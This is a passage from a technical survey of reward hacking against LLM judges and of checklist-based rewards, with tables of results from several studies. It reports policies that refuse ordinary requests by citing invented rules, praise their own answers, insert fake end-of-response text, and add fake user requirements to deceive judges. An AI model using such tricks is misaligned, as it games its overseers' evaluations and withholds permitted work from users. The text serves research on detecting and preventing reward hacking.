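Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale studied reward hacking on open-ended requests. Their training judges were Qwen3 models that had learned from scores given by gpt-oss-120b, the reference judge.

Some of the judges learned to predict the score directly. Others learned to reason in writing first, by imitating both the reasoning and the scores of gpt-oss-120b. These reasoning judges then went through reinforcement learning of their own. If gpt-oss-120b had given a response the score $s$ and the judge gave it $\hat s$, the judge's reward was

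$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81}$$

The divisor is the largest possible squared error on a scale from 0 to 9, and an invalid score earned −1. This stage mainly taught the judges to finish properly, reducing the share of malformed outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%.

The policies were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. When trained with judges that didn't reason, most policies eventually earned the top score of 9 from the training judge on test prompts. The reference judge's score rose for a while and then fell, as Gao and colleagues had found with scalar reward models. This happened with judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though larger judges generally allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall.

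A KL penalty didn't prevent it either. Liu and colleagues tried four weights between 0.001 and 0.1 with the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy, and the reference score fell similarly each time. The penalty applies equally to changes that help the user and changes that only raise the judge's score.

The researchers also gave the same judge criteria that gpt-oss-120b had written for each prompt. The judge still returned one overall score. The criteria brought its scores closer to those of gpt-oss-120b but did not stop the policies from hacking the judge.

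### Judges that reason first

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the outcome seemed much better, as the reference judge's score kept rising along with the training judge's. The table compares these judges with the alternatives. Agreement is measured on fixed responses, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's view of the trained policies |
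|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 0.88 | Score rises, then falls |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with criteria | 0.90 | Score rises, then falls |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without imitation | 0.86 | Score rises, then falls |
| 8 billion, imitating brief reasoning | 0.80 | Severe reward hacking |
| 8 billion, imitating medium reasoning | 0.86 | Better than with brief reasoning |
| 4 billion, imitating long reasoning | 0.86 | Score keeps rising |
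| 8 billion, imitating long reasoning | 0.89 | Score keeps rising |

The judges' brief, medium and long reasoning averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens, respectively. Training with the brief-reasoning judge raised rewards faster than training with the medium-reasoning judge, but it produced policies that the reference judge rated worse. A fast-rising reward may therefore mean only that the judge is easy to exploit.

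Agreement did not reliably predict training results. The 4-billion-parameter judge that imitated long reasoning and the 8-billion-parameter judge that learned without imitation both reached an agreement of 0.86, but the reference score kept rising with one and fell with the other. The agreement test used a fixed collection of responses. During training, a policy moves towards responses that earn high scores, and these may differ from any in that collection.

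Reasoning before scoring did not by itself prevent reward hacking. The fall was less severe with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge that reasoned than with one of the same size that didn't, but it still happened. An unmodified Qwen3-4B also reasoned before scoring. Policies quickly learned to earn high scores from it, but their scores from the reference judge improved little.

### How the policy fooled the reference judge

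With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the reference score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 updates and then much faster. To find out why, Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge. The policy consistently refused the request, citing a usage rule it had made up. It then signalled that the response was over and added an assessment praising its own refusal.

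In one case, a user asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, and the policy refused, citing an invented rule against writing essays. The reference judge treated the rule as real in its reasoning, found the refusal correct, and scored it 9 out of 9.

The judge, gpt-oss-120b, was already instructed to look for text designed to win a high score and to rate such responses very poorly. Liu and colleagues changed the format and content of the instructions and added rules aimed at this trick, but the judge still missed it.

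The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that played no part in training. On Arena-Hard v2, GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a baseline model. The table shows win rates after the benchmark's usual adjustment for style. "Single-response" and "pairwise" indicate whether the training judge evaluated responses one at a time or in pairs.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
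| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama policy, pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama policy, single-response judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

An 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to refuse requests ranked above Gemini 2.5 in creative writing. Before the adjustment for style, the policy trained with the pairwise judge won 99.2% of comparisons in creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts.

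That policy had instead learned to extend the user's request with requirements that its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own and mark the other response down for ignoring them. The policy also repeatedly praised its response and inserted text suggesting that the document had ended.

These extreme results may depend on the starting model. The Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 policies trained with single-response reasoning judges didn't reach the same level on Arena-Hard.

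### When the reference judge shares the blind spot

A rising reference score can mean that the responses are better or that the policy is exploiting a weakness shared by both judges. Liu and colleagues' comparison shows which training judges produce policies that gpt-oss-120b rates highly, but not which produce the most useful policies. A policy trained with a non-reasoning judge, and stopped when its reference score peaked, might serve users better than one that refuses to write an essay.

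The training judges may have picked up the weakness from gpt-oss-120b by imitating its reasoning. That would fit the finding that judges trained without imitation didn't produce policies that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. But imitation can't explain why the tricks also worked on GPT-4.1, so different models seem to share part of the weakness.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a shared weakness in mathematics. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged its own answers to grade-school problems and trained on its verdicts. Zhou deliberately kept its accuracy low by preventing it from reasoning in writing. After training, it approved 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but only about 20% were correct both before and after. Other judges, which had taken no part in the training, also accepted more of its wrong answers:

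| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

Such hacking can open the widest gap between the judge's approval and the policy's accuracy when the policy is often wrong, because the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When the policy could reason in writing and got 84% right, the gap was about 9 points instead of 74.

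### A diversity reward that misled only the training judge

A separate judge can still expose reward hacking if it doesn't share the training judge's errors. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, tried to train a policy to solve maths problems in a variety of ways. Their judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, sorted the correct solutions in each rollout group by approach. In one version, a correct solution earned a bonus of

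$$r_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of solutions that used its approach. If eight correct solutions share one approach, their bonuses add up to 2.8. If they are spread evenly over four approaches, the total is 5.7. The other two versions used $1/n$ and a smoothed form of the square root.

The table shows how many distinct approaches each judge found, on average, in 16 correct solutions. GPT-5.2 was the held-out judge and supplied no rewards. Accuracy is for the competition problems in OlympiadBench.

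| Policy (Qwen2.5-3B) | Approaches, training judge | Approaches, held-out judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.03 | 2.30 | 15.2% |
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 1.70 | 1.79 | 27.8% |
| With bonus $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 1.66 | 1.43 | 29.7% |
| With smoothed bonus | 1.79 | 1.50 | 29.4% |
| With bonus $1/n$ | 1.71 | 1.49 | 29.5% |

In two of three versions, the training judge rated the solutions as slightly more varied with the bonus than when only correct answers were rewarded. The held-out judge rated them as less varied in all three. Accuracy was higher with the bonus, so an ordinary log would not have shown a problem.

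GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than the training judge in the two policies that had never received the bonus and fewer in the three that had, so a constant difference in strictness can't explain the disagreement. With the $1/\sqrt{n}$ bonus, the count fell from its starting level by 18% according to the training judge and by 38% according to GPT-5.2. Lee, Kim and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to write solutions that only the training judge counted as different.

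The researchers had good evidence for trusting GPT-5.2. On 80 pairs of solutions, it agreed with human labels 85% of the time, while two human annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time. They repeated the judging with Claude Sonnet 5 and reached the same conclusions. But the human-labelled solutions came from base models, so the agreement rate doesn't show how accurate GPT-5.2 is on solutions written to impress a judge. The experiment also tested only one policy size.

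### Self-praise and a rule-based anchor

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a simpler form of reward hacking. Its policy simulates computer environments by predicting what a real terminal, website or app would return after a command or click. A judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The average rating, multiplied by five, gives a score between 5 and 25.

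The policy learned to add phrases to its predictions saying that the operation had succeeded and that every field was correct. It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised the score without making the simulation more accurate. The team took three countermeasures:

- For some predictions, a program checks correctness and gives 0 or 25. The team combined the judge's score with this one at a ratio of nine to one.
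- The judge's instructions separate content that the command fully determines, such as the contents of a file, from details that naturally vary, such as timestamps. Content of the first sort must match the real output exactly, so praise there earns nothing.
- The training code extracts the prediction and sends only that to the judge, which never reads the policy's reasoning.

Self-praise can't change the result of the rule-based check, but the check is a weak safeguard. If the ratio applies to the two scores for a single prediction, passing the check adds 2.5 points, while self-praise that raises all five ratings by one level adds 4.5. With the check alone, a wrong prediction with self-praise would then outscore a correct one without it, so the other two measures matter too.

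The team's benchmark also gives the judge the real output to compare with the prediction. Three judges, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, ranked the tested models almost identically, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. The judges could still share a mistake, but a false claim of success is easier to spot when they can compare it with the real output.

### Why more judges add less than expected

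An obvious safeguard is to ask several judges. If their errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ judges carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. The dependence was even stronger among the most accurate frontier models, including models from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine frontier models from seven families on questions with 100 human annotations each. They were worth about two independent judges, and the best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel.

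Those figures come from ordinary evaluation, whereas training rewards a policy for exploiting mistakes that the judges share. When Zhou used the unanimous verdict of three judges as the reward, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while the policy's accuracy did not change. The share accepted by a fourth judge, which was not used in training, rose from 56% to 85%.

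*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have made the same mistake. A reference judge is usually stronger than the policy, so it is likely to overestimate the policy's accuracy.

Judges may also prefer the way language models write. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people's blind ratings of human and machine stories differed significantly on only two of eleven dimensions. A language model's ratings of the same stories differed on all eleven and systematically favored machine writing.

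### Judges that solve the problem first

Answers that a program can check, such as the results of running code, are the clearest independent evidence. Zhou got similar evidence from a judge that has no reference answer by requiring it to write its own answer before comparing that answer with the policy's.

After training, the judge, Qwen3-4B, accepted 72% of the policy's wrong answers when told to recompute each solution and reject it if in doubt. It accepted 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. The judge could see the policy's solution in both cases, so the difference seems to come from committing first. In another version, Zhou rewarded the policy using verdicts from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's solution. That judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

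Having the judge commit to an answer first only works if the judge can solve the problem. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the grade-school problems. But on programming tasks, committing first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge easier to exploit, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method also needs a final answer that can be compared, which an essay doesn't have.

### When human ratings help

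Human ratings are independent of the judge, but people miss errors too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) raised human approval by 6 to 14 points but barely improved correctness. The table shows how often the raters misjudged whether an output was correct.

| Task and reward | Rater errors before training | After training |
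|---|---|---|
| Question answering, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Question answering, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Human ratings are therefore good evidence only about faults the raters can detect. Anyone can see when a response refuses to write the essay, but a subtle bug or a false claim about a long document can fool a person as easily as a model judge. To find faults like these, raters need tests, sources or enough time.

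Researchers often check the reference judge against a sample of human ratings. The sample should include responses from trained policies, because a judge can agree with people on ordinary responses and still have weaknesses that training exploits. In the 2026 study *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, for example, three of the researchers rated 150 responses from 11 models for harmful behaviour without knowing the model, the stage of training or the judge's score. Their agreement with the judge was 0.79, compared with 0.81 among themselves.

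The researchers used the judge to track changes during training, not absolute levels, because it rated some kinds of response as less harmful than they did. They also chose responses with a wide range of scores, which makes good agreement easier to reach. A check for reward hacking should focus on the highest-scoring responses from late in training. In Liu and colleagues' study, reading a handful of those would have revealed the refusals that two strong judges missed.

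## Checklists as rewards

A judge that returns one score must choose the criteria, check the response against them and weigh the results in a single step. A checklist separates these steps. It lists the criteria for a prompt, the judge decides whether the response meets each one, and a formula combines the verdicts into a reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, describes two main uses. In tasks that no program can check, the checklist supplies the whole reward. In mathematics, it can supplement the final-answer check by penalising faulty reasoning that reached the right result.

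### One prompt, three criteria

Take again the prompt from Dash and colleagues whose answer needs exactly three bullets, has to mention Paris and can't contain the word "travel". With $K$ criteria, the simplest checklist reward is the share that the response meets:

$$R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

Here $v_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that the response meets criterion $k$, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge makes no mistakes and the policy writes four responses, none of which follows the whole instruction.

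| Response | Three bullets | Mentions Paris | Avoids "travel" | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | 0.67 | +0.78 |
| B | no | yes | no | 0.33 | −0.26 |
| C | yes | no | yes | 0.67 | +0.78 |
| D | no | no | no | 0 | −1.31 |

A pass-or-fail reward would give all four responses a zero, so the policy would learn nothing from them. The checklist reward ranks them, but it also makes response A more likely, even though A contains the forbidden word.

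### Who writes the criteria

In most methods, a language model writes each checklist before training starts and the list then stays fixed, so the judge applies the same criteria to every response to a prompt. This should reduce noise, since Hu and colleagues found that writing new criteria for each reading more than doubled the variance of a judge's scores.

If a prompt spells out its requirements, it may be enough to write a checklist from. Dash and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 only the prompt and asked for yes-or-no questions covering everything essential to a correct answer, and nothing else. Most lists had five to eight questions. The usual faults were irrelevant questions (such as whether a response about Paris is engaging), questions that combined two requirements, requirements split too finely, and missing requirements.

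However, a prompt alone doesn't show how responses tend to go wrong. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had four small models answer each prompt. A model with 72 billion parameters then listed the ways a response could fail and weighted each criterion from 0 to 100. On 50 prompts, the researchers preferred these lists 56% of the time and lists written from the prompt alone 38% of the time. The biggest difference was that criteria in the response-based lists more often tested one thing at a time. Policies trained on those lists met every constraint in 75.3% of cases on FollowBench, a benchmark of prompts with several constraints, compared with 72.8% for the prompt-only lists.

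Questions for experts need criteria that contain facts, so *Rubrics as Rewards* also gave the checklist writer a reference answer. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Its criteria include applying the dosing formula, recommending about 150 milliequivalents, and explaining why doctors don't correct the whole deficit at once. Policies trained on such checklists scored 35.9% on HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations, compared with 32.0% for checklists written without the reference answers and 34.8% for checklists written by people.

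In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write questions from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents, each question with five to ten weighted criteria. During training, the judge receives the response and the source passage, which the policy never receives.

### From criteria to a reward

The most careful way to apply a checklist is to call the judge once per criterion. In Dash and colleagues' experiments, each call contains the prompt, the response and one question, and the judge answers only yes or no. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also judges criteria separately by default, to avoid the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on others. This takes more calls: judging eight responses on six criteria requires 48, compared with eight when each response gets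 a single score.

Asking the judge for verdicts on the whole list at once takes less compute than asking about each criterion separately. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CheckEval*, saw no noticeable difference between the two methods in a pilot test. But in Zhang and colleagues' training experiments, judging all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings.

A judge can also score each criterion on a scale instead of answering yes or no. Viswanathan and colleagues sampled 25 scores from 0 to 100 for each criterion and averaged them. When a program could check a criterion exactly, such as whether a text contains a certain letter three times, they averaged its result with the judge's. Sampling three scores instead of 25 cut the time needed to grade the training data from 92 hours to 32 on a machine with eight graphics processors. This made little difference to results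 on IFEval and on InFoBench, another benchmark of instruction following. On FollowBench, the gains became less consistent, especially for constraints on content and situation. Averaging more scores therefore seems to help most when a criterion is hard to judge.

If some criteria matter more than others, the reward can be a weighted average:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

*Rubrics as Rewards* gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, criteria that guard against a common mistake 0.9, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. These labels may matter little. Removing them raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, but the paper also reports two scores 1.3 points apart for what appears to be the same setup. Other methods set the weights during training, according to how well each criterion separates the responses.

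### One overall score from a judge that has read the list

A checklist can also guide a single overall rating. In what *Rubrics as Rewards* calls implicit aggregation, the judge reads all the criteria, weighs them itself instead of using a formula, and rates the whole response from 1 to 10.

Averaging separate verdicts with a formula reduces the effect of noise, because a mistake on one criterion changes only part of the reward and mistakes in opposite directions can cancel. A single overall score lacks this protection, although clear criteria may still make the judge more consistent. But when Liu, Yu and colleagues gave their judges written criteria and asked for one score, the policies still learned to exploit the judges.

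*Rubrics as Rewards* reports that the overall score trained better policies than the weighted sum of separate verdicts, and it describes the weighted sum as sometimes brittle. The best-known early success of checklist rewards therefore doesn't depend on averaging verdicts.

### Less noise but credit for incomplete answers

Dash and colleagues worked out when separate verdicts on each checklist item should make a better reward than one overall yes or no. They call their method for training with checklists Soft-RLVR, after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

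The first half of the argument concerns noise. Let $\mu_k$ be the chance that the judge answers yes on criterion $k$ for a given response. If the verdicts are independent, the variance of their average is

$$\text{Var}(R) = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu_k(1-\mu_k) \le \frac{1}{4K}$$

because $\mu_k(1-\mu_k)$ is never more than 1/4. One yes-or-no verdict can have a variance of up to 0.25. With three criteria the limit is 0.083, and with eight it is 0.031.

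Dash and colleagues take the ideal reward to be 1 for a response that meets every criterion and 0 for any other. A checklist gives partial credit, so it overrates responses that meet only some of the criteria. They call the excess the relaxation gap, $\Delta$. For a response that misses any criterion, $\Delta$ is the share of criteria it meets.

When the judge gives one overall verdict, it accepts a complete response with probability $p$ and rejects a failed one with probability $q$. When it judges a single criterion, it answers yes for a met criterion with probability $p'$ and no for an unmet one with probability $q'$. The difference between its yes rates on met and unmet criteria is $\alpha' = p' + q' - 1$.

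Theorem 1 compares the policy updates that the two rewards produce with the update from the ideal reward. If the verdicts are independent, the checklist's update has a mean squared error no larger than the overall verdict's in either of these cases:

- The response is complete, and $p' \ge p$.
- The response has failed, and

$$(1 - q' + \alpha'\Delta)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \le 1 - q$$

The right side of the inequality is the error of the overall verdict. A failed response should earn 0, but the judge gives it a 1 with probability $1-q$, so the average squared error is $1-q$. On the left, $1 - q' + \alpha'\Delta$ is the average checklist reward of the failed response. Its square measures its distance from 0, and $1/(4K)$ is an upper bound on the variance of that reward.

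### The theorem with measured error rates

Dash and colleagues estimated these rates by having gpt-oss-20b judge responses from the untrained policy and comparing its verdicts with those of a program that checks each constraint. For the overall verdict, $p$ was 0.477 and $q$ was 0.662. For single criteria, $p'$ was 0.873, $q'$ was 0.717 and $\alpha'$ was 0.590.

The first condition holds easily, since 0.873 is greater than 0.477. For a failed response to a prompt with three criteria, the right side of the second condition is 0.338. If the response meets one criterion, its average reward is 0.283 + 0.590/3 = 0.480. Squaring that and adding 1/12 gives 0.313, which is less than 0.338, so the second condition also holds.

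| Criteria met, out of three | Average reward | Left side | Right side | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.34 | holds |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.34 | holds |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.34 | fails |

A longer checklist doesn't fix the last case, because more criteria reduce only the variance. If a failed response meets two-thirds of its criteria, the squared term alone is 0.46. Near misses are also likely to make up more of the failures as the policy improves, so partial credit may do more harm late in training than early on.

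Dash and colleagues report that 81.5% of the sampled responses satisfy a related condition, which requires only that the checklist's average error be no larger than the overall verdict's. For a failed response, the condition is $\alpha'\Delta \le q' - q$, and $q' - q$ is only 0.055. With ten criteria or fewer, a failed response can satisfy this only by meeting none of them. The 81.5% therefore consists of responses that meet either all the criteria or none, so it offers little reassurance about partial credit.

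However, the theorem's condition is stricter than GRPO requires. GRPO compares responses within a group, so the reward gap between a complete response and a near miss matters more than the near miss earning 0.68 instead of 0. By the same estimates, a complete response earns 0.87 on average, 0.20 more than a near miss. The overall verdict separates them by only 0.14, with much more noise. A checklist can therefore be the better reward for GRPO even where the theorem's condition fails.

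That advantage shrinks as lists grow. Going from three criteria to eight reduces the reward gap between a complete response and one that misses a single requirement from 0.20 to 0.07, but reduces the standard deviation of the complete response's reward only from 0.19 to 0.12. A longer list therefore makes the total reward less noisy but makes a single failure harder to detect.

### Are the verdicts independent?

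The limit of $1/(4K)$ assumes that a judge's errors on different criteria are independent. A halo effect breaks this assumption. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in 12 language models that scored essays on several traits. After statistical adjustment, the remaining correlation between a judge's scores on different traits averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

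The formula for the effective number of judges also applies to criteria. If verdicts on different criteria have a correlation of 0.26, six of them reduce noise about as much as 2.6 independent verdicts would, and no number of them would match four. These figures are a rough guide, because the measured correlation depends heavily on the statistical model and the set of essays. For the same human raters, it was between 0.00 and 0.26 in one analysis and between 0.36 and 0.59 in another.

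Unequal weights cost much less. Bhattarai and colleagues show that independent weighted criteria are worth

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

equally weighted ones. The sodium bicarbonate question has seven criteria, which under the weights given above are worth 6.4. A correlation of 0.26 would reduce seven equally weighted criteria to 2.7. Bhattarai and colleagues note that systematic and correlated errors don't average away.

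A real judge's errors can be systematic. The judge in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) accepted 10.4% of the elements missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those present. These errors can't cancel out because nearly all of them go in the same direction. Five of the 130 criteria also accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, whereas the theorem assumes that every unmet criterion has the same chance of a wrong verdict.

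Separate criteria still have an advantage over repeated votes. When a judge answers the same question five times, it mostly repeats its mistakes, as Yang, Hou and Yang found. If it answers five different questions instead, it can get each one right for a different reason, and a mistake it always makes on one criterion affects only a fifth of the reward.

### Policies trained with checklists

Viswanathan and colleagues compared the same judge with and without a checklist. In their method, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote two responses to each prompt, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored both. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on some criterion and trained the policy on them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

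| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 |
| Judge without a checklist | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 |
| Skywork, a scalar reward model | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 |
| Judge and programs with a checklist | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 |

Training with the checklist improved the policy on all four benchmarks, though by only 0.1 points under IFEval's stricter scoring, while training without it made the policy slightly worse on all four. Part of the improvement came from the programs, but without them the checklist policy still scored 73.8 on FollowBench, 3.5 points above the policy trained without a checklist.

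The scalar reward model was better for general chat. Its policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 41.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 37.1% for the checklist policy. The reward model also predicted people's preferences more accurately, choosing the right response on 89.9% of difficult chat prompts, compared with 80.7% for the checklist. But once again, greater accuracy did not always produce the better policy.

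*Rubrics as Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 updates, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one experiment on HealthBench, the trained policy scored 23.9% when the judge gave a plain rating from 1 to 10, and 35.9% when a checklist guided the judge's overall rating. Much of this gain came from the reference answers used to write the checklists. The policy scored 31.7% when the judge compared each response directly with a reference answer, without a checklist, and 32.0% when the judge used a checklist written without reference answers.

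HealthBench is also a favorable test for this method, because it grades responses against written criteria. In the paper's main comparison, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the final policies, so it was not an independent reference judge. GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of advanced science, avoids both problems because its questions are multiple-choice. The relative gain over a plain score was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and factually correct, did worse than lists written for each prompt.

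Other experiments extend the method but don't show what the splitting itself adds. Bhattarai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on their document-based criteria, and it improved on four mathematics and science benchmarks unrelated to the documents. They compared it with the untrained model, not with a policy trained on an overall score. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, applied checklists to the policy's reasoning and kept a scalar reward model for the final answer. Across five policies, training with the checklist beat the same training without it by 8 to 11 percentage points in head-to-head comparisons.

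### How much the judge and the checklist matter

Dash and colleagues ran the most informative training experiments, because a program can check every constraint in their 56,339 training prompts. The checklist runs did not use the program's results to train the policy, Command R7B. After 500 updates, the policy's IFEval score had risen from 73.9 to 84.2 with gpt-oss-20b as the judge and to 85.0 with gpt-oss-120b. With the program's results as the reward, it reached 88.9, a practical ceiling for this setup.

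They also varied the judge and the author of the checklist separately. These are the IFEval scores after 200 updates:

| Source of the checklist | gpt-oss-20b as judge | gpt-oss-120b as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained policy | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| The true constraints | 85.9 | 86.6 |

The program reached 87.2 at the same stage, so with the true constraints as the checklist, the judges' mistakes lowered the score by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. Replacing the true constraints with DeepSeek-R1's list lowered it by another 2.6 to 3.5 points, and replacing them with the untrained policy's list lowered it by 5.6 to 10.8. With these two judges, the quality of the checklist mattered more than that of the verdicts. But a good checklist is not enough if the judge is too weak. DeepSeek-R1's checklist brought no improvement when the judge was a fixed copy of the untrained policy.

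The direct test of splitting the judgment compares the checklist with one overall yes or no from the same judge:

| Judge | Benchmark | Checklist | One overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | IFEval | 84.2 | 80.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | IFEval | 85.0 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MATH-500 | 90.2 | 88.0 |

A score near 85% on IFEval's 541 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The difference with the larger judge could therefore easily be due to chance, and the 3.4-point difference with the smaller judge is suggestive but not conclusive.

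Dash and colleagues take this to confirm that checklists help most when the judge is noisy. The measured error rates only partly support that. The two judges were almost equally accurate on single criteria, and the larger judge's overall verdicts accepted only 55% of the responses that the program passed. By the theorem's first condition, the larger judge should also have gained a good deal from a checklist.

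The researchers argue that many of these rejections were not random errors. If a prompt asks for two science-fiction books and a closing phrase, the program only counts the items and looks for the phrase, while a judge might reject *1984* and *Brave New World* as political fiction. That verdict counts as an error because it disagrees with the program, but it may still be a useful reward. If so, the estimates of $p$ exaggerate how noisy an overall verdict is.

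The comparison also changes two things at once. A checklist reduces noise, and it breaks ties by allowing more than two possible rewards. Averaging several overall verdicts, with the same number of judge calls, would help show which change produced the gain with the smaller judge.

### Do checklists make judges more reliable?

Two studies of fixed texts seem to have conflicting results on this. *CheckEval* tested 12 judges on summaries and chat responses. People chose the aspects of quality to cover, GPT-4o expanded them into a list of yes-or-no questions, and each text's score was the share of yes answers. Average agreement between judges was 0.45 higher with checklists than with numerical ratings, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

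Most of the judges also agreed more closely with human ratings than they did with G-Eval, a common rating method. GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.50 on summaries and from 0.52 to 0.64 on chat responses. A few judges agreed less, including Mistral-Small, whose correlation on chat responses fell from 0.58 to 0.47.

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*. They tested eight judges with six ways of writing checklists, and examined whether it helps to use a checklist only when a judge's repeated verdicts are inconsistent. This selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 cases when judges chose the better of two responses, but in none of the 48 when they scored one response at a time, as they do in most training.

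That second result doesn't show that checklists are useless for scoring, because it concerns selective use and comes from a test of only 250 responses, on whose quality human raters agreed only moderately. Every judge's best and worst results at scoring both came from some kind of checklist, and its results without one fell in between. The benefit depended on how the checklist was written, and no way of writing it was best for all judges.

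The two studies also used their lists differently. *CheckEval* uses a formula to count the yes answers. Furuhashi and colleagues had the judge answer each question and then give its own overall result, which didn't have to follow from those answers. Their findings therefore apply more to checklists used as guidance than to rewards that average separate verdicts.

### Higher scores and steadier runs

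Almost all the training results above are scores of finished policies. A method can raise the final score without making training more stable. Evidence of stability would require repeated runs with different random seeds and results from several checkpoints within each run.

RLCF can't provide such evidence because the judge scored all the responses before training began, so the policy could not drift during training towards new responses that the judge overrates. Dash and colleagues had the judge score new responses throughout training, but they tried several learning rates and reported only the best run for each setting, so their results don't show how often a run went wrong.

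*Rubrics as Rewards* makes a claim about consistency across different judges, not across repeated training runs. With four judges of different sizes, policies trained with checklists scored between 25.0% and 27.9%, and policies trained on plain scores scored between 22.0% and 25.4%. The checklist range is slightly narrower, but only because of the smallest judge. Without that judge, the policies trained on plain scores range from 24.9% to 25.4%, and the checklist policies vary more. The paper's confidence intervals for GPQA-Diamond come from testing each finished policy ten times, so they don't measure variation between training runs either.

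Some runs with checklists were unstable, including the self-judging policy that collapsed into always answering yes and the virtual try-on run whose reward rose and then fell.

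## How policies exploit checklists

A policy can raise its checklist score in three ways without giving better answers. Suppose a parent writes "My baby has a fever". The checklist's one vital criterion, worth 10 points, is that the answer must say that a baby under three months with a fever needs urgent medical care, and explain why. Six minor criteria, such as mentioning fluids and light clothing, are worth 5 points each.

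- **Judge error:** The answer says only that young babies should see a doctor, and the judge awards the 10 points anyway.
- **Missing criterion:** The answer meets every criterion but also suggests aspirin, which can cause a rare and serious illness in children. It loses nothing, because no criterion covers unsafe drugs.
- **Compensation:** One answer gives the urgent advice and one minor point, and earns 15. Another omits the urgent advice, covers all six minor points, and earns 30.

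A more accurate judge would correct only the first of these. The third exploits the partial credit that Dash and colleagues analysed.

### When the judge accepts unmet criteria

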